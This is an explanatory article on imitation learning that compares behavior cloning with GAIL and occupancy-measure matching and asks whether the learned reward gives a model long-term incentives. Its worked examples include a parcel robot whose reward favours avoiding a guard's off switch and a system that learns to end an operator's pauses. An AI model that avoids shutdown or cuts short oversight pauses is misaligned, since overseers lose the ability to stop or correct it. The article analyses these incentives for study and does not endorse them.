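# Adversarial and occupancy-matching imitation learning, and whether its learned reward creates long-term incentives

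## Two ways to learn from demonstrations

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from records of someone else acting. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines it as approximating an expert's behavior from a dataset the expert provides. The "expert" need not be skilled. For instance, the theory in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lets the expert follow any rule, good or bad. Engineers use imitation learning when a task is easier to show than to specify, such as driving a car or tying a knot.

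*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes two main ways to learn from demonstrations. Behavior cloning (BC) trains a model to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. An early example is ALVINN, a 1988 driving system whose small neural network learned to turn camera images into steering angles. The second method infers a way of scoring behavior from the demonstrations, then uses reinforcement learning to train the learner to score well. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the subject of the next section, uses the second method, with a classifier as the scorer.

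Both methods aim at the same behaviour, but they may train for it differently. The open question is whether the reinforcement learning step teaches the learner to choose actions for their later effects, such as staying switched on, where plain copying would not.

### A robot with an off switch

Suppose a robot carries parcels around an office building. At each time step it is in one of three *states*: the lobby, the back corridor, or off. In the lobby it picks up a parcel and has two possible *actions*. If it takes the shortcut past the front desk, it hands over the parcel there at once, and a guard then switches it off. If it takes the long way into the back corridor, it delivers the parcel there one step later and returns to the lobby for another. Nobody switches the robot back on, so off is an *absorbing state*, one that the robot never leaves.

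The *transition* probabilities P(s′|s,a) are the chances of reaching each next state s′ after taking action a in the current state s. A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The *reward* r(s,a) is a number assigned to each step, here 1 for a delivered parcel and 0 otherwise. When the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the setup is a Markov decision process, the standard model in the field.

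What a reinforcement learner maximizes is the *return*, the sum of present and future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, always going the long way earns 0 now, 0.9 for the delivery one step later, 0.729 for the delivery two steps after that, and so on, for a total of about 4.74. The shortcut earns 1 and then nothing, so the long way is better. With γ = 0, the shortcut is better because only the immediate parcel counts. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, calls an agent with γ = 0 "myopic". In this building, the preference switches at a γ of about 0.62.

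### Behavior cloning and its loss

Now let a person drive the robot by remote control while it logs every state and the action she chose there. That gives N pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ). BC looks for the policy that makes the logged actions as probable as possible, or equivalently minimizes

L(π) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ).

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives this loss with the opposite sign. Policies that output a single action rather than probabilities use other losses, such as squared error. Suppose the log has ten lobby visits, and the driver took the long way in nine and the shortcut in one. A policy that gives each route a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 on those ten pairs. The average loss is lowest, at 0.33, when the policy gives the long way a probability of 0.9.

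That one shortcut put the robot permanently out of service, but it is only one of N terms in the loss, with the same weight it would have had if the guard had been absent. The formula doesn't include the transition probabilities or the order of events, so shuffling the pairs and discarding the time stamps changes neither the loss nor its gradient.

This is because the driver determined the training states before training began. The list s₁, …, s_N stays the same however the policy changes, so the learner cannot lower its loss by bringing about different states. Training therefore neither rewards nor penalizes an action for what follows it. This is a drawback in practice, because a running policy does determine its own later inputs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy is in control.

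A cloned policy can still behave far-sightedly. If the driver avoids the front desk because she wants the robot to keep running, the clone will avoid it too, because the loss trains it to copy the actions that resulted from her planning. Foster and colleagues analyse BC at the level of whole trajectories (the full sequences of states and actions) and find that under suitable conditions its performance need not degrade as the task gets longer. The choice of data can also make the policy reflect outcomes. If someone deletes every run that ended at the front desk, the clone learns never to go there, although the loss still doesn't take consequences into account.

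The same description fits much of language-model training. Sun and van der Schaar treat pre-training and supervised fine-tuning as BC on text, where the state is the preceding text and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word).

### Reinforcement learning: credit through later states

Reinforcement learning works from the learner's own trials. Its central quantity is the action value Q(s,a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards:

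Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over next states and V(s′) is the expected return from s′ onward. The second term is how credit gets from later states back to the present choice. For a robot that otherwise goes the long way, Q is 4.74 for the long way and 1 for the shortcut. The immediate rewards alone, 0 and 1, would rank them the other way round.

BC raises log π(a|s) for every logged pair, with equal weight. The basic policy-gradient method, a common form of reinforcement learning, also adjusts log π(a|s), but it uses pairs from the learner's own runs and weights each one by the rewards collected. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, an appendix to its teaching notes, proves that rewards from before an action can be dropped from that weight, leaving the sum of the rewards from the action onward. With γ = 0.9, the long way gets an average weight of 4.74 and the shortcut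 gets 1, so the update shifts probability toward the long way. With γ = 0, it shifts probability toward the shortcut.

One system can use both methods in turn. Osa and colleagues describe how AlphaGo, the program that beat a human Go master, first learned to predict moves from 30 million positions in recorded games, then improved by reinforcement learning against itself. The first stage rewarded it for playing like the recorded players, while the second rewarded it for winning, which a single move affects only through the rest of the game.

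### Occupancy measures

The imitation methods in later sections compare the learner with the expert by where each of them spends its time. The tool for this is the *occupancy measure*, which Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, define as

ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π).

The occupancy of a state-action pair is how often the policy reaches state s and takes action a, with later visits discounted. Summing it over actions gives the state occupancy, d(s). Summing d(s) over all states gives 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9, so dividing by 10 turns each value into a share of discounted time.

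Two policies for the robot show how it behaves. The expert always goes the long way, while the learner takes the shortcut one time in five. Both start in the lobby. Each state's total equals its share of the starts plus γ times the flow in from other states (and from itself, if the robot can stay there). For the learner this gives

- d(lobby) = 1 + 0.9 × d(corridor)
- d(corridor) = 0.9 × 0.8 × d(lobby)
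- d(off) = 0.9 × [0.2 × d(lobby) + d(off)]

and for the expert the same equations hold with 1 in place of 0.8 and 0 in place of 0.2. The solutions are:

| State | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 5.26 | 2.84 |
| Back corridor | 4.74 | 2.05 |
| Off | 0 | 5.11 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

The learner deviates from the expert one time in five at a single decision, and as a result spends half of its discounted time in the off state. On the expert's log, this deviation gives a BC loss of −log 0.8, about 0.22, at each lobby step and zero at every other step. If the guard stopped switching robots off, the BC loss would stay the same, but the right-hand column of the table would be very different. So unlike the BC loss, a training signal built on occupancy measures depends on where actions lead.

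The expected return is the sum of ρ(s,a) × r(s,a), so knowing ρ is enough to compute a policy's return under any reward function. The expert's return is 4.74, from 4.74 deliveries in the corridor at 1 each, which matches the earlier figure. The learner's is 2.61, from 2.05 in the corridor and 0.57 at the desk (both rounded). Ho and Ermon also rely on an earlier result that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. Dividing ρ(s,a) by d(s) recovers that policy. For the learner's shortcut, 0.57/2.84 gives back 0.2. The division only works where d(s) is above zero, so an occupancy measure carries no information about what the policy would do in states it never reaches.

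### Why long-run reward raises a worry

The robot is rewarded only for delivering parcels, not for staying on. Yet at γ = 0.9 the best policy avoids the guard, because a robot that is off delivers no more parcels. The same would hold for most other tasks we might reward, such as watering plants or patrolling the stairs. Agents that maximize long-run reward often do better by keeping their options open, and being switched off removes all of them. This is the informal version of the worry about power-seeking in AI systems. A later section covers theorems that try to make it precise.

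The argument holds only if being off lasts and is worse than what the agent could otherwise get, and neither is guaranteed. In the *Finite Markov Decision Processes* chapter, a robot collects empty cans and shuts down when its battery runs flat. Someone then rescues it and recharges it fully, but it loses 3 points. Without that penalty, the robot would have no reason to visit its charger, since running flat would get it a full recharge anyway. The sign of the reward also matters. A robot that loses a point for every step it is on, and nothing once it is off, does best to go straight past the front desk.

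### Three things "incentive" can mean

Arguments about whether imitation "creates incentives" to stay on, or to steer toward familiar situations, tend to slide between three different claims.

1. **The update.** Does the training update credit an action with its later effects? For BC it does not. For reinforcement learning with γ above zero it does.
2. **The optimum.** Does the best solution of the training objective favour actions for where they lead? This can come out differently from the first. BC's best solution, given enough data and a flexible enough model, is the expert's own policy, so it takes the long way whenever the expert does. Conversely, a method could pass credit back through time in every update and still have nothing but the expert's policy as its best solution.
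3. **The trained network.** Does the finished system pursue later states as goals, including in situations unlike those in training? Suppose the guard moves to the back corridor. A network that has learned "turn left in the lobby" rolls straight into him. One that has somehow come to aim at staying on looks for another way round. Both could have had identical records in the original building.

The discussion below keeps the three apart because evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next. One can read the first directly off an algorithm, and proof can settle the second, at least in idealized settings. The third is an empirical question about particular networks. The training objective alone cannot settle it, because the objective scores behaviour only in situations that training covers, while a network's goal becomes apparent outside them.

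## How GAIL trains a policy against a discriminator

In the three-state office building, a few equations give both occupancy measures exactly. No such equations are available for a simulated humanoid with 376 sensor readings, and the expert provides only a small sample of recorded steps. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) therefore uses a classifier to estimate the mismatch between the occupancy measures. Ho and Ermon took the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network generates images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The first network is trained to make its images harder to distinguish from real ones.

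An image generator can learn directly from the discriminator, because gradients pass back through the image. Gradients can't pass back through a policy's later states in the same way, because those states depend on the environment's transition probabilities, which the algorithm doesn't know. GAIL therefore turns the discriminator's output into a reward and trains the policy with reinforcement learning.

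### The training loop

GAIL starts with a fixed set of demonstrations, a policy network and a discriminator network D(s,a), whose output is the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. It then repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator to increase E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_learner[log(1 − D(s,a))]. This is ordinary classifier training, which raises D on the expert's pairs and lowers it on the learner's.
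3. Give each of the learner's pairs the inner reward r(s,a) = −log(1 − D(s,a)).
4. Estimate Q(s,a), the discounted sum of inner rewards from that pair onward.
5. Adjust the policy so that actions with a high Q become more probable.

Ho and Ermon instead define D as the probability that a pair came from the learner, and their policy minimizes a cost of log D. Replacing D with 1 − D and flipping the sign gives the reward in step 3. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) uses the same form. The reward is 0.11 when D is 0.1, 0.69 when D is 0.5 and 2.30 when D is 0.9. It is never negative, which has side effects that a later section covers.

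For step 5, Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy's action probabilities, so that noise in the estimate of Q does not change the policy too much. Step 5 can also include a bonus λH(π), where H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are.

The parcel robot shows what the discriminator's scores look like. For a single pair, the quantity in step 2 is ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D), where ρ_E and ρ_π are the expert's and the learner's occupancies. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best possible discriminator:

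D(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) / (ρ_E(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a)).

Suppose again that the expert always goes the long way, the learner takes the shortcut one time in five, and γ is 0.9.

| State and action | Expert ρ | Learner ρ | D | Inner reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby, long way | 5.26 | 2.27 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Lobby, shortcut | 0 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| Back corridor | 4.74 | 2.05 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Off | 0 | 5.11 | 0 | 0 |

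For this learner, Q is 6.47 for the long way and 0 for the shortcut. Only 1.20 of the 6.47 comes from the turn in the lobby. The rest comes from the corridor and the rounds that follow.

### Where later states get their weight

The robot's immediate rewards already favour the long way, so this example doesn't show whether later rewards matter. Suppose instead that immediate and later rewards favour different actions. Action A has an inner reward of 1 and leads to states with an inner reward of 0.1 at every later step. Action B has an inner reward of 0.5, as do the states at every later step. The discriminator's output D is 0.63 for A, 0.39 for B and the states after it, and about 0.10 for the states after A.

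At γ = 0, A wins by 1 to 0.5. At γ = 0.9 the totals are

- Q(A) = 1 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.9
- Q(B) = 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.0

and B wins. The preference switches at a γ of about 0.56. Above that, the update favours a less expert-like act now in exchange for more expert-like states later. BC makes no such trade.

These Q values hold only for one version of the discriminator. A D of 0.39 means the learner already visits B's states more often than the expert does. As the policy shifts toward B, it will visit them even more often, and the next discriminator updates will lower their score. So each update does push the policy toward later states, but which states it pushes toward changes as the discriminator changes.

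In practice γ is close to 1. Ho and Ermon set it to 0.995, so a reward 138 steps ahead counts half as much as an immediate one. Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents while varying over 50 design choices, and found the discount factor to be one of the most important settings. Values from 0.97 to 0.99 worked well on all their tasks. At those values, a reward's weight falls to half after 23 to 69 steps.

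### Why this amounts to matching occupancy measures

GAIL's reward may look like an ad hoc choice, but Ho and Ermon derive it from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward under which the expert does better than every other policy. Write E_π[r] for a policy's expected return under a reward r, which is the sum of ρ_π(s,a) × r(s,a). Their version picks the r that maximizes

E_expert[r] − max_π (E_π[r] + H(π)) − ψ(r).

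This objective compares the expert's expected reward with the highest score any policy can achieve, where the score is expected reward plus a bonus for randomness, H(π). The penalty ψ(r) rules out or discourages some rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the resulting r then finds the policy that maximizes E_π[r] + H(π).

Both stages work on the same expression:

L(π, r) = Σ [ρ_E(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a)] × r(s,a) − H(π) − ψ(r).

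The reward is chosen to maximize L, and the policy is chosen to minimize it. Inverse reinforcement learning fixes the reward first and then optimizes the policy for that reward. The key step in the proof swaps that order. Any weighted average of two valid occupancy measures is itself valid, and L is convex in ρ and concave in r. Under those conditions, a standard minimax theorem guarantees the same solution in either order.

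So fix the policy first and let the reward respond. The highest value that Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π) × r − ψ(r) can reach depends only on the gap between the two occupancy measures. Call it d(ρ_π, ρ_E). The policy then has to minimize

d(ρ_π, ρ_E) − H(π).

Reinforcement learning on a reward found by inverse reinforcement learning gives the same policy as directly minimizing a kind of distance between the learner's occupancy measure and the expert's. The penalty ψ determines which distance.

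This relationship is an example of *duality*. Suppose we require the learner to visit every state-action pair exactly as often as the expert does. We can enforce this constraint by using the reward r(s,a) as a Lagrange multiplier. We raise it for pairs that the learner visits too rarely and lower it for pairs that it visits too often, until the learner can no longer gain by violating the constraint. If ψ is constant, the multipliers can grow without limit, so the learner must match the expert exactly. This reward keeps the learner's visits in line with the expert's, but it need not resemble anything the expert was trying to achieve. AIRL, which a later section covers, tries to recover a reward that does.

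Matching the demonstrations exactly is the wrong goal when the data are finite. In a large environment, most state-action pairs never appear in the demonstrations, so a policy that matched them exactly could never visit those pairs. Earlier methods avoided this problem by allowing only rewards built from a few hand-picked features. Those methods scale well, but Ho and Ermon point out that they can fail to imitate the expert if no such reward explains its behaviour.

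GAIL's penalty allows any positive reward and is an average over the expert's own data:

ψ(r) = Σ ρ_E(s,a) × [r(s,a) − log(1 − e^(−r(s,a)))].

It is large when expert pairs get a reward near zero. Substitute r = −log(1 − D), and the bracket becomes r − log D. The two terms in ρ_E × r then cancel, which leaves

Σ ρ_E log D + Σ ρ_π log(1 − D).

This is what the discriminator maximizes in step 2, so training it amounts to finding the best penalty for each state-action pair. Substituting the best discriminator from earlier gives, up to a constant, the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* between the two occupancy measures. This divergence measures how far each of them lies from their average, and it is zero only when they are equal. As Orsini and colleagues note, it is symmetric, so doing things the expert never does counts as heavily as failing to do things the expert does. It is also bounded, so no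 single mismatch can carry an infinite penalty.

### What happens at exact success

If the learner matches the expert exactly, D is 0.5 for every pair they visit, and the inner reward is log 2, or about 0.69, for all of them. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) gives GAIL's reward under a perfect discriminator as log(1 + ρ_E/ρ_π). The reward therefore depends only on the ratio of the expert's occupancy to the learner's, which is 1 for every visited pair when the two match.

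If D is 0.5 everywhere and γ is 0.9, the reward is flat and Q is 6.93 for every action in every state. For the parcel robot, the shortcut now has the same value as the long way, as long as the training run keeps scoring the robot after the guard switches it off. The policy can therefore drift toward the shortcut. If it does, the learner starts reaching the off state, the next discriminator updates lower the score there, and the long way becomes better again.

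In the ideal case, and without the entropy bonus, GAIL's best solution is therefore the expert's own policy, as it is for BC, even though each GAIL update credits actions with their later effects. This is true only in states the expert visits. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) confirms that matching occupancy measures doesn't determine the policy in other states. The best discriminator is also undefined in those states, because both occupancies are zero. A real discriminator network still outputs some number there, but the objective doesn't determine it.

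In *C-GAIL*, Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) define success as the policy matching the expert's and D equalling 0.5. They prove that with the entropy bonus, training moves away from this point even if it starts there. The reward at this point is the same for every action, so only the bonus affects the policy's update, and it makes the policy more random. Without the bonus (λ = 0), training that starts at this point stays there. Ho and Ermon used λ = 0 on every task except one, so this problem doesn't affect most of their results. But training that starts elsewhere may not reach the success point even without the bonus. Luo and colleagues prove that it does so only for a modified algorithm, in a simplified setting with one-step trajectories, and only from nearby starting points.

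### Why practice stops short of this

Real training differs from the ideal case in three ways. First, the discriminator is trained on a limited sample of the expert's behaviour. A flexible enough network can memorize that sample and distinguish it from any other data, including new data from a perfect imitator. D then falls toward 0 on all of the learner's pairs, and so does the reward, which is as uninformative as a D of 0.5. Orsini and colleagues report that overfitted or overly accurate discriminators can make the policy hard to train, and that restraining the discriminator matters most on harder tasks.

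Second, the networks have limited capacity, so neither the best discriminator nor the expert's exact policy may be within reach.

Third, training alternates between the two networks, so each policy step relies on a discriminator that has not finished adapting to the current policy. *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) notes that in practice the discriminator seldom reaches its optimum. Luo and colleagues describe the usual symptom, performance that oscillates during training.

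For these reasons, a nearly flat reward doesn't prove that the learner has succeeded. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL on a robotic version of Klask, a table game in which magnets under the board move each player's peg. The discriminator's loss settled at about 0.68, close to the 0.69 that pure guessing gives. When they varied the distance between peg and ball, the discriminator's output moved only between 0.50 and 0.52. Yet the learner played badly, mostly sitting passively near the centre.

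A weak discriminator seems a more likely explanation than a good learner. The policy used as the expert in simulation never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, while the GAIL learner ran at its limit of 1.0 on 99.65% of steps, so the discriminator should have been able to tell them apart by speed alone. The training setup also froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the learner's samples passed 75%. Sohm and colleagues warn that the speed difference confounds their probe, and they don't present the result as a fundamental limit of GAIL.

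### The original experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL in 2016 on nine simulated control tasks. Three were classic small problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The other six used a physics simulator and ranged from Reacher, in which a jointed arm moves to a target, to Humanoid, in which a 3D figure runs. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning on each task's true reward. The demonstration sets were small, with one to 25 trajectories on most tasks and 80 to 240 on Humanoid, and about 50 state-action pairs per trajectory. GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the physics tasks other than Reacher.

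The table gives average scores on the true reward, where higher is better. The Reacher figures for GAIL are those without the entropy bonus.

| Task | Trajectories | BC | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 160 | 3,655 | 10,120 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 11 | −6.2 | −6.1 | −4.1 |
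| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

On Humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with the smallest dataset, while BC reached at most about 60% of the expert's score with three times as much data. On Reacher with four trajectories, GAIL did worse than a random policy, which scores −43.2. An entropy bonus of λ = 0.001 improved GAIL's score to −32.4, which was still well below BC's.

The Humanoid result fits the idea that credit for later states helps when small errors build up over a long run. A humanoid that leans slightly too far soon reaches a posture that no demonstration covers, whereas a reaching arm cannot stray as far from its demonstrations. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) found a similar pattern on three simulated tasks, where BC fell behind GAIL as the planning horizon grew. But part of GAIL's advantage on Humanoid may come from an always-positive reward,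 which favours long episodes whether or not they look like the expert's, and longer episodes go with better performance on that task.

GAIL needed few demonstrations but a huge amount of interaction with the environment. On Humanoid it trained for 1,500 rounds of 50,000 state-action pairs, or 75 million pairs, compared with about 4,000 demonstrated pairs in the smallest dataset. Reacher took 10 million pairs. BC needed no interaction. Ho and Ermon describe GAIL's requirement as comparable to what it took to train the experts from the true reward. They expected that starting from a BC policy would speed up training considerably. Orsini and colleagues later tried this and found very little gain in most environments, because the untrained discriminator and value estimates usually spoiled the cloned policy early in training.

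Orsini and colleagues also give a reason for caution about the scores. They compared human demonstrations with ones generated by trained policies on only two tasks, but found that the best design choices differed between the two sources. They conclude that generated demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, and all of Ho and Ermon's demonstrations were generated.

### Performance and use since 2025

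Recent work still treats instability as the main weakness of these methods. Chirra and colleagues trace part of it to the formula that turns D into a reward. GAIL's formula still gives a reward of 0.13 for a pair that the learner visits seven times as often as the expert does, and they argue that rewarding near-random behaviour in this way makes the signal noisy. They used a language model to search for a better formula on one simple video game. The formula they found stays between 0 and 1 and gives almost no reward for such pairs. On that game it brought the learner's behaviour 20% closer to the expert's than GAIL did, and it also beat GAIL on average across the other games and simulated robots they tried. The improvement is empirical and not guaranteed, since the new formula doesn't correspond to any distance of the kind derived above.

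*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how many demonstrations and practice episodes different methods need to bring the error down to ε. For general problems with an expert that may act randomly, both BC and earlier adversarial methods need a number of demonstrations that grows as 1/ε², and the adversarial methods also need about 1/ε² practice episodes. Zhou and colleagues reduce both numbers to about 1/ε, but for an objective with added penalties on the reward and the policy, so the rates are not directly comparable. They also point out that BC's success rules out any general claim that imitation requires practice in the environment.

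In robotics, the most common descendant of GAIL is the *adversarial motion prior* (AMP), which many recent humanoid projects use to make a robot move naturally. The discriminator learns to separate reference motions from the policy's own, and its output becomes a "style" reward (*Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control*, 2026). Engineers add this to a task reward. *DAMP* (2026), for instance, trains a walking humanoid on a weighted sum of the two.

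*Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) uses two discriminators, one for getting up after a fall and one for walking and running. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the discriminator contact forces and momentum instead of poses. Its simulated, reference-guided training cut the time to recover from a push by 47.9% compared with AMP. *HuMBLE* (2026) describes the adversarial approach as sensitive to reward scaling, discriminator design and other settings, and offers a non-adversarial alternative that runs on the Atlas and Unitree G1 humanoids.

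These robots are weak evidence about how imitation alone affects a policy's incentives. The task reward in the walking, running and recovery system includes a penalty for falling. If that robot gives up a little speed to stay upright, the penalty could explain that without the discriminator.

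## What matching visited states adds to copying actions

GAIL beat BC by a wide margin on Humanoid and lost to it on Reacher. Unlike BC, GAIL compares states as well as actions, but it also practises in the environment and measures mismatch differently. A little algebra isolates the comparison of states, and a 2019 experiment was designed to do the same in practice.

### Splitting the mismatch into states and actions

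The algebra uses the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), which measures how badly a distribution q fits a reference distribution p. It is zero only when the two are equal, and swapping p and q can change its value.

Scale the occupancy measures so that each sums to 1. Each one is then a state share times an action probability, ρ(s,a) = d(s) × π(a|s), so the log of their ratio is a sum:

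log(ρ_E/ρ_π) = log(d_E/d_π) + log(π_E/π).

Averaging this over the expert's state-action pairs gives

KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π) = KL(d_E‖d_π) + Σ d_E(s) × KL(π_E(·|s)‖π(·|s)).

The sum on the right, the action term, is the BC loss with unlimited demonstrations, minus a constant for the randomness of the expert's choices. BC minimizes only this term. The state term, KL(d_E‖d_π), compares how often the expert and learned policies visit each state. This term accounts for an action's later effects because d_π depends on the transition probabilities.

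For the parcel robot that takes the shortcut one time in five, the state term is 0.72 and the action term is 0.12. So about 86% of the mismatch comes from which states the robot visits, and BC doesn't measure that part.

Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse KL divergence:

KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) = KL(d_π‖d_E) + Σ d_π(s) × KL(π(·|s)‖π_E(·|s)).

In the reverse version, the action term averages over the learner's states, so an action's effect on later states changes both terms. This version also penalizes undemonstrated states much more heavily. It is infinite for the parcel robot, because the robot spends some time switched off and the expert never does. The forward version penalizes that time only indirectly, because it leaves the robot less time in the lobby and the corridor.

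If the learner copies the expert perfectly in every state the expert visits, it visits the same states, and both terms are zero. The state term can therefore change the solution only when copying is imperfect, as it nearly always is with limited data.

### The methods as divergences

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) put the main imitation methods into this common form in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*. In the table, u is ρ_E/ρ_π, the ratio of the expert's occupancy to the learner's. AIRL is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, covered in a later section, and FAIRL is a variant they built for their experiment.

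| Method | What it minimizes | Inner reward with a perfect discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| BC | The action term of KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π) | None |
| GAIL | Jensen-Shannon divergence between ρ_π and ρ_E | log(1 + u) |
| AIRL | KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) | log u |
| FAIRL | KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π) | −u log u |

The table is based on a general recipe called f-MAX. It works for any *f-divergence*, a measure of mismatch of the form Σ ρ_π × f(u) for some convex function f. One network estimates the divergence, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on a reward computed from that network's output. Choosing f(u) = −log u gives the reverse KL divergence and the same policy objective as AIRL.

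Choosing f(u) = u log u should give the forward KL divergence, but the reward then reduces to u = ρ_E/ρ_π. Its average over the learner's pairs is Σ ρ_π × ρ_E/ρ_π = 1, whatever the policy does, so Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that this reward gives the policy no training signal. FAIRL instead uses the reward −u log u, which averages to −KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π).

This reasoning has a gap. The policy trains on a reward that stays fixed during each update, so the update depends on which state-action pairs get more reward, not on the average reward. Suppose the expert picks each of two actions half the time, while the learner picks A 90% of the time and B 10%. The supposedly useless reward u gives 0.56 to A and 5 to B, which correctly pushes the learner toward B. FAIRL's reward gives 0.33 to A and −8.05 to B, which pushes it the wrong way. Ghasemipour and colleagues note that FAIRL severely punishes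 visits to regions where the expert spends more time than the learner, and suggest that the learner covers the expert's behaviour from the outside inwards. FAIRL worked well in their experiments, but it is a less clean forward-KL method than it appears in the table.

### An experiment to separate the two explanations

Ghasemipour and colleagues wanted to know why adversarial methods beat BC even though both would recover the expert's policy in the ideal case. Their first hypothesis was that reward in common tasks depends more on the state than on the action, so matching the expert's states helps. Their second was that adversarial methods benefit from minimizing reverse KL, which concentrates the policy on things the expert clearly does and might produce better runs when data are scarce. Minimizing forward KL instead leads the policy to cover everything the expert does, even if it also does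 some things the expert never does.

FAIRL was meant to test whether BC does poorly because of its direction of divergence or because it doesn't match visited states. FAIRL uses the same direction as BC but also matches states, so if it did as well as AIRL, the direction could not be the main reason for BC's poor results.

The tests used four simulated walking and running robots, with 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Only every twentieth step of each demonstration was kept. The table gives scores for 32 demonstrations, averaged over three training runs, with each policy taking its most probable action.

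| Task | BC | AIRL | FAIRL | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 872 | 8,347 | 8,302 | 8,418 |
| Ant | 147 | 5,984 | 6,365 | 6,978 |
| Walker | 726 | 4,433 | 4,807 | 4,874 |
| Hopper | 2,253 | 3,425 | 3,428 | 3,460 |

With only four demonstrations, AIRL and FAIRL scored nearly this well, while BC scored 82 on Ant and −62 on HalfCheetah. Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that state matching explains most of the advantage over BC. They leave the other hypothesis open and mention grid-world experiments by Ke and colleagues that favour the reverse direction.

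The gap to BC is so large that some effect of this kind is hard to doubt, but the paper's word "conclusively" seems too strong given FAIRL's odd reward. The BC baseline also behaves strangely, as its score on Walker fell from 1,804 with four demonstrations to 726 with 32.

DAgger runs the learner, asks the expert what it would have done in each state the learner reached, and trains the learner to copy those answers. It gives actions no credit for the states they lead to, yet the DAgger column shows that it did at least as well as the adversarial methods. This suggests that BC's main problem is a lack of training in the states it ends up in, which more copying can fix when an expert is available to label those states. However, DAgger had a big advantage in data, since the expert labelled 8,000 new steps in each of 200 rounds. Adversarial methods don't have those labels, so they give actions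 credit for the states that follow.

Ghasemipour and colleagues also removed the action term. They specified by hand how often a system should be in each state and trained policies to match, without demonstrations or a task reward. One simulated arm learned to trace a wave in the air, and another learned to push a block around a chosen region of a table without letting it leave. These policies had no actions to copy, so the state term alone was enough to make them choose actions for the states those actions lead to.

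### Returning to the road

To see how the state term helps, suppose a learner drives along a road and slips off it with probability 0.02 per step. The expert never left the road, so the demonstrations contain no recoveries. Off the road, one of ten actions takes the learner back.

BC has no training data for states off the road. If it picks actions there at random, it returns with probability 0.1 per step. Since it leaves the road with probability 0.02 per step, in the long run it spends 0.02/(0.02 + 0.1) = 16.7% of its time off the road. A learner that always takes the returning action spends 0.02/(0.02 + 1) = 2.0% of its time there. The BC loss is the same for both learners because it only measures behaviour on the road. The state term of the forward KL divergence is 0.18 for the random learner and 0.02 for the one that always returns.

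GAIL can find the returning action by trial and error, but only if actions get credit for reward in later states. No off-road action appears in the demonstrations, so a perfect discriminator gives all ten a D of 0 and an inner reward of 0. At γ = 0, all ten therefore have the same value. On the road, the demonstrated action gets a reward of about 0.80 against the random learner, so at any γ above zero the returning action has the highest Q.

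BC often does better than this example suggests. A real network that has learned to steer toward the middle of the road may well generalize and do the same from the verge. But GAIL trains the policy to make this recovery, instead of relying on generalization as BC does.

The same calculation applies when the undemonstrated state is not a mistake. Suppose an operator pauses the system on 2% of steps, the demonstrations contain no pauses, and one of the system's ten possible outputs ends a pause. A system that responds at random is paused 16.7% of the time, while one that always ends the pause at once is paused 2.0% of the time. Matching the expert's occupancy favours the second system. The discriminator cannot distinguish a ditch from an operator's decision to pause the system if the demonstrations include neither.

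This pull arises only if the system can affect the pause, training keeps scoring it while it is paused, and the demonstrations contain fewer pauses than the learner experiences. If the operator had paused the demonstrator just as often, and the demonstrator had waited each time, ending a pause early would be a mismatch, and training would discourage it. A later section covers permanent pauses, where the sign of the reward matters.

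### How errors grow with the length of the task

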